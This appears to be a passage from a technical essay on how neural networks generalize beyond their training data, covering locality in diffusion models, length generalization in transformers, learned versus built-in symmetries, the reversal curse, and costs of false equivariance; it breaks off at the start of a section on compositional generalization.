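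The advantage is less clear in a later comparison. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) used one procedure to compare all the formulas against a different network. On CIFAR10, Kamb and Ganguli's formula scored 0.66, the correlation-based one 0.69, the plain Wiener filter 0.72 and another trained network 0.93. On human faces, the correlation-based formula had a lower squared error than Kamb and Ganguli's locality-only version but a slightly lower $r^2$. On animal faces, its $r^2$ was much lower, at 0.38 against 0.60. The planted W is therefore stronger evidence that data can shape locality than the ranking of the formulas is.

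The architecture matters too. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it again, produced new, fairly realistic faces. A version that shrinks it four times has wider windows and mostly copied training images. One that shrinks it twice produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels made the faces blurry, even though the window size stayed the same. Because the data were also the same, neither the data nor the window size can fully explain the results. In a revised summary of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects image quality, but maintain that its main role is to capture locality already present in the data.

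The two views lead to different predictions for a new kind of data, such as photos of butterflies, whose left and right wings match. If locality comes from the convolutional design, a generator trained on these photos will often draw mismatched wings. If it comes from the data, the strong correlation between the wings should make the network sensitive to both, so the wings should match. An engineer could make either prediction before training, the first from the design alone and the second by calculating the correlations in the photos.

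The planted W supports the second forecast for any network whose windows can reach from one wing to the other. The condition is needed because a network cannot use pixels it has no connection to, however strongly they are correlated in the data, as the ResNet's limit of 17 pixels shows. The correlation method also considers pixels only two at a time, so it can miss rules that involve more of them. If every butterfly had an even number of spots but the spots were otherwise random, no pair of pixels would reveal the rule, and the method would give no reason to expect the network to follow it.

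### Longer strings

A similar argument applies to transformers that process text, but the new inputs are longer than any in training. Researchers call success on these longer inputs length generalization. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions in a string, with weights that can depend on both the symbols and their positions. A model trained on strings of up to 50 symbols has no examples of what to do at position 120. Whether it does the right thing there depends on how it uses position.

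Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, identified two ways of using position that generalize to inputs longer than those in training. In the first, attention depends on the distance between two positions, such as "one step back", and ignores position beyond some fixed distance. This combines locality with symmetry under shifts. The second is a repeating pattern, such as treating odd and even positions differently. Attention can still reach any distance by matching symbols, so the answer may depend on the whole string.

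The theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each length $n$, the learner finds the transformers that give the right answer on every string of up to $n/2$ symbols and picks one that is close to the simplest. Large weights, extra layers and attention based on position all count against simplicity. If a transformer can do the task at all lengths using only the safe kinds of positional information, then beyond some value of $n$, the learner's choice is correct on all strings up to length $n$. This is because the simplicity penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training strings are that long.

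To find out which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can count earlier symbols of a given kind and add, subtract and compare the counts. The theorem applies to any task that a C-RASP program can do using only the safe positional relations. The table lists some tasks that extend to longer strings and some that do not, according to both the theory and the experiments.

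| Task | Extends? | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more As than Bs? | Yes | Comparing two counts |
| Are the brackets properly nested? | Yes | Checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones, and that the totals match |
| Copy a string with no repeated symbols | Yes | Finding the last symbol copied and writing the one that followed it |
| Copy a string with repeated symbols | No | Telling apart several places where the same symbol occurs |
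| Is the number of 1s odd? | No | Tracking an answer that flips with every 1 |
| Add two long numbers | No | Lining up digits that are far apart |
| Recall the most recently stored value | No | Finding the latest of many similar symbols, at any distance |

The proof that copying fails is based on how much information must pass from the first half of a string to the second. If a transformer uses position only in the safe ways, a message that grows with the logarithm of the string's length is enough. Checking whether the two halves are identical requires the whole first half. For a half of 1,000 binary symbols, that is 1,000 bits, compared with about 10 bits times a constant that depends on the transformer. Whatever the constant, the check requires more bits than the message contains once the string is long enough.

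Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. Of the 17 simple formal languages in a standard collection, they had found a suitable program for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers succeeded on the 13 and failed on the four. Other ways of classifying the languages by difficulty predicted the results much less well.

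Nested brackets appear among the successes, but many of Li and colleagues' models learned only to count brackets. Those models never saw strings such as `))((` in training, whereas the idealized learner gets the right answer for every short string, including that one.

Transformers can generalize to longer strings much better on one task than on another that looks similar. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found a sharp difference between two formal languages, one containing all strings made by joining copies of "ab" and "bbaa", and the other containing those made from "ab" and "aabb". No earlier theory could explain the difference. They worked out exactly which of the languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize have a C-RASP program, and they gave an efficient procedure for checking any such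 language. The procedure can be run before training a model, and in their experiments its predictions were more accurate than those of existing classifications.

The theory offers much less guidance on how long the training strings must be. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that for C-RASP programs with two or more layers of counting, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program. If the transformer uses fixed-precision arithmetic, as real computers do, a sufficient length exists, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with program size.

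Models may also partly generalize to longer inputs on a task outside the safe class. The same paper describes 2021 experiments on addition, in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers allowed some generalization to 60 digits, even though the theory gives no guarantee for addition at any length.

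## Can a network extend a symmetry to cases it has not seen?

A small child sees toys from every side but usually sees a wardrobe only from the front. If the child has learned from the toys that turning an object doesn't change what it is, they should still recognize a wardrobe lying on its back. Perin and Deny (2024) gave neural networks a version of this problem in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*.

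Perin and Deny rotated each MNIST image by multiples of 45° to produce eight poses. They trained networks on nine of the digits in all eight poses and on the remaining digit, such as 5, in every pose except upright. They then tested the networks on upright 5s, and repeated the experiment leaving out each of the other upright digits in turn. They used a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them through attention.

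All three networks were about as accurate on new images of digits in poses from the training set as on the training images, but they were far less accurate on the withheld pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, although some networks on other tasks suddenly start to generalize after very long training. Using more closely spaced angles improved accuracy gradually, with no jump to suggest that a network had learned the rule, and with enough angles the networks recognized the withheld pose.

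The second premise of the four-premise argument fails here. The symmetry holds and determines the right answer for an upright 5, but the networks do not use it.

### Why nearness decides the answer

Perin and Deny explain the result with the same idealization that Favero used, an extremely wide network. Such a network behaves like a kernel machine. A kernel $k(x, x')$ is a measure of how similar two inputs are, and here the network's architecture fixes it before training. The output for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs:

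$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x, x_i).$$

Training only sets the weights $\alpha_i$, so that $f$ gives the right answers on the training set.

Suppose two classes, A with the label $+1$ and B with the label $-1$, each have one image in each of $N$ poses, and the $2N$ images are arranged around a ring so that A and B alternate. If the poses are evenly spaced, the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are on the ring. The table of all similarities is then circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted by one place.

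The eigenvectors of a circulant table are waves around the ring, and each frequency has its own eigenvalue $\lambda$. The labels $+1, -1, +1, -1, \dots$ are themselves a wave, the fastest one possible, with eigenvalue $\lambda_N$. If we hide one image and predict its label from the others, the error is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1/\lambda_N}{\text{average of } 1/\lambda \text{ over all frequencies}}.$$

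This follows from a standard result about kernel machines. If $K$ is the table and $y$ is the list of labels, the error on a hidden image $i$ is $(K^{-1}y)_i / (K^{-1})_{ii}$. Because $y$ is an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_N$, the numerator is $1/\lambda_N$, apart from its sign. The denominator is the average of the inverse eigenvalues. The prediction for a hidden image of A is $1 - \varepsilon$, so the network classifies it correctly if $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

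The smallest case has two poses per class. Each image has similarity 1 to itself, $t$ to the other pose of its own class, and $s$ to each image of the other class. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are $1 + 2s + t$, $1 - t$ (twice) and $\lambda_N = 1 - 2s + t$.

| Similarity to own class, $t$ | Similarity to other class, $s$ | Error $\varepsilon$ | Prediction for a hidden A |
|---|---|---|---|
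| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.01 | −1.01 (wrong) |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 (right) |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 (right) |

In the top row, the hidden image looks more like the other class than like its own class in another pose. This can easily happen with digits. Perin and Deny point out that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. The prediction becomes correct if the classes are further apart (a smaller $s$) or the poses are closer together (a larger $t$), which is why more closely spaced angles helped in the experiment.

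The training set includes B in both poses in all three rows, but the network uses these images only as examples of B and learns nothing from them about what rotation does. Perin and Deny conclude that standard networks succeed on a missing pose when it is near enough to poses they have seen, but have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that is not built into them.

Built-in invariance corresponds to $t = 1$ in the formula, because the network then treats all poses of an image as the same. As $t$ approaches 1, $1/(1-t)$ grows without limit and the error falls to zero. Perin and Deny prove that this happens for shifted images if a convolutional network averages over all positions in its last step. A convolutional network that ends in a fully connected layer can fail on shifts withheld from training, even though its filters are shift-equivariant.

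The averaging network also did surprisingly well on withheld *rotations*, which its design does not cover. Its errors were small but not zero, and the theory does not fully explain them. Perin and Deny suspect that a digit and its rotated copies have similar local details. If so, the network's locality partly made up for its lack of built-in rotational symmetry.

Real digits do not alternate neatly around a ring, so Perin and Deny approximated the similarity table by averaging it to make it circulant. The resulting formula still predicted errors well for pairs of digits. With all ten digits and 13 examples of each, it roughly matched how the accuracy of an ordinary trained network rose with the number of angles.

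The assumption of a fixed kernel is more serious, because real networks form new features as they train, which made a large difference on Favero's hierarchical tasks. Perin and Deny accept that networks which learn features might also learn symmetries in some cases, perhaps on richer datasets than MNIST. They also mention training methods that pair each image with a transformed copy of itself. Networks trained this way do generalize three-dimensional rotations to new kinds of object to some extent. The evidence that networks have no mechanism for extending a symmetry to unseen cases is therefore strong for ordinary training on small image tasks, but much weaker beyond them.

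### When training covers every transformation

Engineers often add transformed copies of every training example to the data, a method known as data augmentation. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) analyzes infinitely wide networks that start from different random weights and are all trained on fully augmented data. It proves that the average of their outputs is exactly equivariant at every stage of training and on every input, including inputs nothing like the training data, even though the individual networks are not equivariant.

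*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) shows that the result also holds for networks of finite width. If the distribution of random starting weights favours no orientation, each starting network is as likely as its rotated counterpart. Training on symmetric data changes both in the same way, so they remain equally likely, and their biases toward particular orientations cancel when their outputs are averaged. The architecture must not favour an orientation either, which rules out, for example, a convolutional network whose filters have a lopsided shape.

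Suppose someone trains such a collection on digits in all four right-angle rotations and then shows it a photo of a shoe. The average output will be the same for all four rotations of the shoe, but, as with built-in symmetry, it may still be wrong. The guarantee applies to an average over infinitely many networks, though Gerken and Kessel found that a small number came fairly close in practice.

Perin and Deny's results are consistent with the theorems, which assume that the training data contain every transformation of every example. The withheld pose breaks that assumption.

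Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested an intermediate case. They trained a small transformer on three-dimensional shapes from ten categories, given as lists of points, applying only small rotations, shifts or changes of size, and then tested it on larger transformations. The learned invariance extended beyond the training range. On rotations, the transformer was almost as accurate as PointNet, a network with special modules for realigning shapes. DeepSets, a simpler network, did little better than guessing on large shifts.

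The reason seems to be that the attention between two points can depend on their dot product, the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates, which rotation leaves unchanged. For example, the points $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$ have a dot product of 3. A quarter turn moves them to $(0, 3)$ and $(-2, 1)$, and the dot product is still 3. A network that relies on dot products is invariant to every rotation, including rotations absent from its training data. Santos-Escriche and colleagues studied a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies of each shape and found that its attention pattern hardly changed when they rotated new shapes.

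Networks that receive pixels have no such convenient quantity. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also transformed every category in training, so they did not test whether a network can carry a symmetry from some categories to another. Their result does show that "nearness" is too simple a general account, because some architectures can compute a quantity that respects the symmetry everywhere, and training on part of the range can be enough for them to start using it.

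### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Researchers outside the companies that build leading models cannot run the withheld-pose test on those models, because the training data are enormous and mostly secret. They can only test poses that are probably rare in the data.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested object recognition with computer-generated images of 51 kinds of object, such as a stretcher seen from an odd angle. People and models chose between two names for each image, so guessing would give 50%. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects. Five networks built purely for vision averaged 99.6% on upright objects but only 67.1% on rotated ones. The best of them scored 70.1% on rotated objects, despite training on 3.6 billion images.

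The selection of images made the test harder for networks. Ollikka and colleagues used another vision network to find poses, and that network had got nearly half of the rotated images in the test wrong. The five networks averaged 54.2% on those images and 80.0% on the rotated images it had got right, which is still well below people.

Models that handle both images and text varied widely on rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%. All three date from 2024, and current models are much stronger in general. Gemini's score shows that a network can roughly match people on this test, but not whether it learned something general about rotation or saw many more poses in training.

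People also needed time to recognize rotated objects. When they saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing, their accuracy fell to 69.8%. Their mistakes still differed from the networks'. All the vision networks classified the stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, but most people used its overall shape and identified it correctly even at that speed.

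To recognize a rotated object, a network needs only invariance, which lets it ignore the angle. To judge how far the object has turned, it needs a representation that changes with the angle in a regular way, such as an equivariant one. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between noticing a rotation and measuring it. Given two views of the same object, GPT-5.4 could tell whether the object had turned 97.9% of the time. When asked whether the turn was small, medium or large, it was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing.

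When Wang and colleagues asked three smaller models for the exact angle an object had turned, at least 92% of the answers were 0°, 90° or 180°. Without the pictures, more than 97% of the answers were still one of these three angles, which suggests that the models had learned a strong bias toward them from text. Including the pictures changed 37% of the answers, but almost all of the resulting gain in accuracy came from pairs in which the object had not turned. However, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity estimated the rough size of the turn more accurately than the models' answers did, so the models had some information about the turn that they failed to use.

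*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) draws a related distinction between recognizing an upside-down image and predicting how an image will look after a half-turn. It finds that models' failures at prediction are not simply failures to recognize rotated images.

### From "A is B" to "B is A"

Facts have a symmetry too. If Alice's husband is Bob, then Bob's wife is Alice. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that reversing a fact requires changing the relation to its inverse as well as swapping the names. Language models that learn a fact in one direction often cannot produce it in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse.

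*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this in nearly the same way as Perin and Deny tested rotation. The researchers used an existing collection of 20,000 made-up facts about 1,000 entities, with each fact written both forwards and backwards. They trained a small transformer on everything except the backward versions of 200 facts, so the other 19,800 gave it ample evidence that every relation could be reversed. After ordinary training to predict the next word, the model got almost none of the 200 withheld versions right.

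Another training method hides some words and has the network fill them in. Accuracy on the 200 facts rose to between 99.5% and 100%. But when Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first entity in a fact, accuracy fell back to zero. The method worked because it trained the network to predict the first entity from the second, even though the sentences were always in forward order.

The networks' internal activity also suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues found no simple, consistent step from a fact to its reverse, although they could not rule out a more complicated one. As with the digits, better coverage in training improved the score, but there was no clear evidence that the networks had learned the general rule.

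Models trained on next-word prediction can learn to reverse facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data and raised a billion-parameter model's score on reversed facts from almost zero to 50%. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts from such data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to the order of words in training rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations. In its controlled experiments, training on both orders largely removed the problem.

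The failure is now much milder in leading models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They first checked which facts each model had stored by having it complete the original text. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed it. When the model could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

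In multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models have learned the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. But if a question lists Oasis as a possible answer, a model may instead start from the name and recall the club, without reversing the fact. Reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model list several bands and check each one. Many Wikipedia facts also appear elsewhere on the web in the opposite order. High scores on reversed questions are therefore weaker evidence of a learned symmetry than success on Coda-Forno and colleagues' 200 withheld facts would have been.

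### Small changes to easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader kind of consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes as one original and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. A model that had learned the right symmetries would handle all four equally well.

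The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

A drop like this can happen even if variants are no harder for the model than the original questions. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower score measures how reliable a model is, but we can't tell from it alone whether a new layout caused a mistake or the model would sometimes have missed the original question too. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so we can learn little from it about how often models fail on easy questions in general.

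Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. A model can work out a reversed fact by recalling candidates and checking them, but this helps little if it has misread the picture.

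## What goes wrong where an assumed symmetry does not hold?

A network can have a symmetry that the world lacks, either because a designer built the symmetry in or because the network trained on transformed copies of the data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish three cases, illustrated here by a digit classifier that gives the same answer when an image is rotated 180 degrees. A rotated 0 is still a 0, so the symmetry is correct. A 6 becomes a 9, which is also in the data but has a different label, so the symmetry is incorrect. A 4 becomes a shape that doesn't look like any digit in the data, so the symmetry is extrinsic, meaning that it links a familiar input to one that the training distribution would never produce.

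Let $x$ be an input that occurs in the data, $g$ a transformation, and $f$ the function that gives the right answers. If $g \cdot x$ also occurs in the data, the symmetry is correct when $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$ and incorrect otherwise. If $g \cdot x$ never occurs, the symmetry is extrinsic. The definition applies to each pair of $x$ and $g$ separately, so a single task can contain all three cases, as digit recognition does.

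### The cost of an incorrect symmetry

An invariant classifier has to give one label to a whole orbit. If the inputs in an orbit $O$ have different correct labels, the classifier will get some of them wrong, and the best it can do is choose the label with the most probability behind it. Its error on that orbit is then the probability of everything else:

$$k(O) = \min_y \sum_{z \in O,\ f(z) \neq y} p(z).$$

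Adding up $k(O)$ over all orbits gives a lower bound on the total error. In Wang and colleagues' example with four inputs, the symmetry swaps the first two, which have different labels and probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. It also swaps the other two, which share a label. A classifier that respects the symmetry must give both inputs in a pair the same label. On the first pair, it does best to choose the label of the more probable input, which makes it wrong with probability 0.3. The second pair adds no error, so the lower bound is 0.3. More data can't reduce the error below this, because the bound applies to every function that respects the symmetry.

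A similar bound holds when the answers are numbers. The best invariant prediction is the average answer over the orbit, and the squared error is at least the variance of the answers within the orbit.

Wang and colleagues tested the bound on printed digits, using a network invariant to quarter-turns and mirror flips. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of the digits, and the network should get at most half of them right, which limits its overall accuracy to 90%. It scored 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary convolutional network. They suggest that it exceeded the limit because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. As they expected, nearly all the lost accuracy was on sixes, where the network scored 63%, and nines, where it scored 76%. On handwritten digits, the invariant network also lost accuracy on twos, because a flipped 2 can look like a 5.

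The bound also closely matched the results of a simulated robot. Its network treated left and right as mirror images, which is correct for stacking blocks but incorrect for pushing red cubes to the left and yellow triangles to the right. If a fraction $c$ of the tasks are stacking, the success rate can be at most $0.5 + 0.5c$. Calculating this limit in advance requires knowing how often each kind of input occurs, which engineers often don't know.

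### When training never tests the symmetry

An extrinsic symmetry adds nothing to the bound, since the transformed inputs have zero probability. For the same reason, a test on familiar data can't show whether the symmetry is true. Suppose all the nines are removed from the training and test sets, which makes half-turns extrinsic for sixes. A network that gives an image and its half-turn the same label could score 100% on the test and then label every 9 as a 6. Likewise, if the training and test data contain only positive numbers, the test can't show whether a learner is right to assume that f(−x) = f(x).

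If the symmetry does hold, the benefit on new inputs can be large. Hongbo Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained small networks to predict how three-dimensional clouds of points move, using only a limited range of orientations. The equivariant network's error was the same at every orientation, though not especially low, at 43% of the error from predicting that nothing would change. An ordinary network trained without rotated copies had about 17 times as much error at the worst new orientation as at the familiar ones. When Wang broke the simulated world's rotational symmetry, the equivariant network's error at unseen orientations rose, but it was still below the ordinary network's when the symmetry was more than half broken.

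An extrinsic symmetry can also affect performance on *familiar* inputs by changing which solutions are easy to learn. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where it helps. A network is given two pictures of three toy ducks and must identify which multiple of 45° the ducks have turned through. When the camera looks down at a slant, rotating the picture is not the same as rotating the ducks, and it produces pictures that no camera in that position would take. A network with this inexact symmetry still outperformed an ordinary one, especially when there were few training examples. The same was true for five other distortions that made the symmetry extrinsic.

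A seventh version reversed the direction of the correct answer whenever the yellow duck stood to the left of the orange one, so the assumed symmetry no longer held. Reversal does not affect turns of 0° and 180°, but for the other six possible turns, half the labels in each orbit now disagree with the other half. The accuracy limit is therefore $\tfrac{2}{8} \times 1 + \tfrac{6}{8} \times 0.5 = 62.5\%$, which matched the network's accuracy.

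The 2023 paper shows how an extrinsic symmetry can do harm. For example, four points might lie directly above or below the corners of a square table, one at each corner. Two diagonally opposite points are above the table and belong to class A, and the other two are below it and belong to class B. A flat sheet at table height separates the classes perfectly. Reflection in the table is an extrinsic symmetry here because none of the reflected points is in the data. A linear model that is invariant to this reflection can't tell above from below, so it has to separate the classes by the points' positions on the table. No straight line does that, so the model gets at most three of the four points right.

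A more flexible network could draw a curved boundary, but it would have to learn a harder problem. In another version of the robot sorting task, the left and right sides of the workspace had different sets of grey shades. The mirror-symmetric network could tell the sides apart only by learning which shades belonged to which side. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network, which could use position directly.

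A network's confidence is little protection against a false symmetry. An invariant network's confidence is the same across a whole orbit, so if it is 99% sure that an image shows a 6, it will still be 99% sure it shows a 6 when the image is turned into a 9. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) studied calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The paper extended Wang and colleagues' bounds to calibration error and tested the effect on artificial data in which the symmetry held for an adjustable share of the points. When that share was low, accuracy fell below about 70%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy reached 25 percentage points. Having the right symmetry did not reliably close the gap. On photographs of galaxies, which have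 no right way up, building in more rotations made a network more accurate, but its calibration varied with no clear trend.

### Mirror-image molecules and gravity

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other. One form of carvone, for example, smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Some networks for chemistry describe a molecule only by the distances between its atoms, which makes them invariant to shifts and rotations. Reflection also leaves these distances unchanged, so such a network must give the same answer for both forms. That is correct for the energy of an isolated molecule but wrong for smell and for optical rotation, the angle through which a substance turns polarized light. The two forms turn the light by equal amounts in opposite directions, so if both are equally common in the data, the network's best prediction is zero for each.

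Gravity breaks rotational symmetry only partly. Turning a table about a vertical axis makes no difference to the cup on it, but tipping the table does. An engineer can build a network with symmetry only under rotations about the vertical, or can make the direction of gravity one of the network's inputs. The second option allows symmetry under all rotations, because the physics stays the same if gravity turns along with the table and cup.

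Small violations of an assumed symmetry may do little harm. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, used simulations of rising smoke in which the strength of the buoyancy depended on where the smoke entered, breaking the symmetry under quarter-turns. On new simulations, a strictly equivariant network had an error of 0.598, compared with 0.580 for one that could depart from the symmetry. In the experiments of *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), an equivariant model kept 88% to 97% of its advantage in learning from data when the symmetry was mildly broken. A model with an entirely wrong symmetry did worse than a model with no built-in symmetry.

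### Testing a dataset for broken symmetry

Photographs show baseballs in every orientation, but coffee mugs are usually upright. A mug on its side is still a mug, so rotating it keeps the label the same but produces an uncommon photograph. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of asymmetry by randomly transforming half of a dataset and training a classifier to pick out the transformed half. If all orientations are equally common, the classifier can do no better than chance, which is 50%. If every image is upright and the transformations are the four right-angle rotations (including no rotation), a quarter of the transformed half will still be upright. Those images are an eighth of the total, so the best possible score is 87.5%. The classifier came close to this score on handwritten digits.

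The classifier scored 98.3% on QM9, a standard collection of small molecules, probably because the software that generated the molecules' shapes also lined them up. It scored 95% on crystals written as text for a language model, where the transformation shuffled the order of the atoms. The order has no physical meaning, but the people or programs that made the files followed conventions for it. *A bootstrap approach for testing invariance under parameterized group actions* (2026) provides a more formal test for mirror symmetry that works even when the mirror's position is unknown.

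A high score means that transformed inputs are rare or absent, which makes the symmetry largely extrinsic. It does not establish whether the symmetry holds for the labels or whether using it will help. On ModelNet40, a set of 3D models of everyday objects, a network trained on the original, aligned shapes scored 78.1% on aligned test shapes and 16.9% on rotated ones. Training on rotated copies lowered the aligned score to 62.0% and raised the rotated score to 62.4%. On the molecules, however, training on rotated copies usually helped or did no harm, even on the original aligned test set.

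Lawrence and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that orientation is a useful clue only for the everyday objects. A simple network that used only a shape's orientation identified 12.5% of the objects, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, while a similar comparison for the molecules showed almost no difference. The second is that a symmetry can hold locally even where it fails globally. When the classifier saw only small neighbourhoods of atoms, its score on the molecules fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. A network that processes small neighbourhoods may therefore receive each small piece in many orientations, even if whole molecules always point the same way.

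### Relaxing the constraint

Engineers can also make a symmetry a preference instead of a strict rule. According to *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026), Finzi and colleagues did this in 2021 by adding a small unconstrained path alongside the equivariant one. A single layer then computes

$$f(x) = \beta W_{\text{eq}}\,x + \alpha W_{\text{un}}\,x,$$

where $W_{\text{eq}}$ respects the symmetry, $W_{\text{un}}$ can be anything, and $\alpha$ controls how far the layer may depart from the symmetry.

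Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, have the network learn a separate $\alpha$ for each layer. They prove that the final size of each $\alpha$ is limited by how far the data are from being symmetric, so it shrinks to zero if they are fully symmetric. Their method raised accuracy on aligned ModelNet40 shapes from 68% to 90% and cut the error in predicting a running person's movements by a third. More surprisingly, it raised accuracy from 68% to 80% on randomly rotated shapes, where the symmetry holds exactly and the unconstrained parts had vanished by the end of training. This is probably because strict constraints can make training harder, so loosening them temporarily helps.

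The method has a weakness on new inputs because it measures asymmetry in the inputs and answers together. It can't distinguish a false symmetry from a true one whose transformed inputs are missing from the training data. A chair on its side is still a chair, but if the training set contains only upright chairs, the method doesn't stop the network from classifying a sideways chair as something else.

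Michaeli and colleagues show how much this can matter. They compared three networks: one was strictly equivariant, one also received each shape's orientation as an input, and one had a symmetry-breaking signal only during training. For the second column, they rotated the shapes without updating the orientation input.

| Network | Accuracy on aligned shapes | Accuracy on rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|
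| Strictly equivariant | 83.7% | 83.6% |
| Also receives orientation | 88.0% | 14.8% |
| Symmetry broken only during training | 84.6% | 84.6% |

Someone choosing by the usual test score would pick the network in the middle row. The network below it scores 3.4 points lower on aligned shapes but keeps the guarantee for rotated ones. That is a good trade-off if the symmetry holds and rotated shapes are at all likely to appear.

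### When the future differs from the past

A model that learns from old records to make predictions about new cases also assumes a symmetry, that changing the date does not change the right answer. Suppose the price of a stamp went up during the period the records cover, and 60% of the records come from before the rise. A model that can't see dates does best on these records by always giving the old price, which is wrong for 40% of them. But everyone uses the model after the rise, so it will be wrong every time. The 40% is the lowest possible error on the training data's mix of dates, and the error in use can be far higher.

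Adding the date as an input removes the bound, because the same question asked before and after the rise becomes two different inputs. But this doesn't determine what the model should do next year. Every future date lies outside the training distribution, so the symmetry is extrinsic there. The gemologist has the same problem with green and grue emeralds.

Predictions can get worse over time even when the laws stay the same. In the smoke simulations, the strictly equivariant network had an error of 0.81 on later moments of the simulations it had trained on, compared with 0.60 on different simulations. The equations had not changed, so the later flows must have been less familiar or harder to predict. Relaxing the rotational symmetry reduced the error on later moments only to about 0.79.

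An engineer could adapt Lawrence and colleagues' classifier test to detect change over time by training a classifier to tell recent records from older ones. A high score would show that the inputs had changed, but not that the answers had. To check the answers, the engineer can train the model on the older records and test it on the most recent ones. A rise in error would be a warning, but a good result would apply only to changes that had already happened.

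## What does compositional structure predict about new combinations?

Suppose a café sells five drinks and five pastries, and a breakfast costs the price of the drink plus the price of the pastry. There are 25 possible breakfasts, but the prices of nine well-chosen ones determine the other 16. For example, a customer could look up tea with each pastry and each drink with a scone. If tea and a scone cost £5, tea and a bun £4, and coffee and a scone £6, then coffee and a bun must cost 4 + 6 − 5 = £5. The fraction of combinations needed shrinks quickly as the number of parts grows. If an answer is a sum of $k$ terms, one for each part, and each part has $n$ options, then $1 + k(n-1)$ examples can determine all $n^k$ answers. With six parts and ten options for each, 55 examples can determine a million answers.

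Compositional generalization means behaving correctly on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. If networks exploit compositional structure, they should be able to do this, and the café example shows how much they could gain.

But the examples must connect the parts. Suppose the customer knows the price of every pairing of the first two drinks with the first two pastries, and of the other three drinks with the other three pastries. These 13 prices include every item on the menu but don't determine any of the remaining 12. Adding £1 to each of the first two drinks and taking £1 off each of the first two pastries would leave all 13 prices the same but change the price of every other breakfast.

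The answer must also be a sum. Suppose it is instead the product of two signs, and a learner has seen three of the four cases:

| | Second sign + | Second sign − |
|---|---|---|
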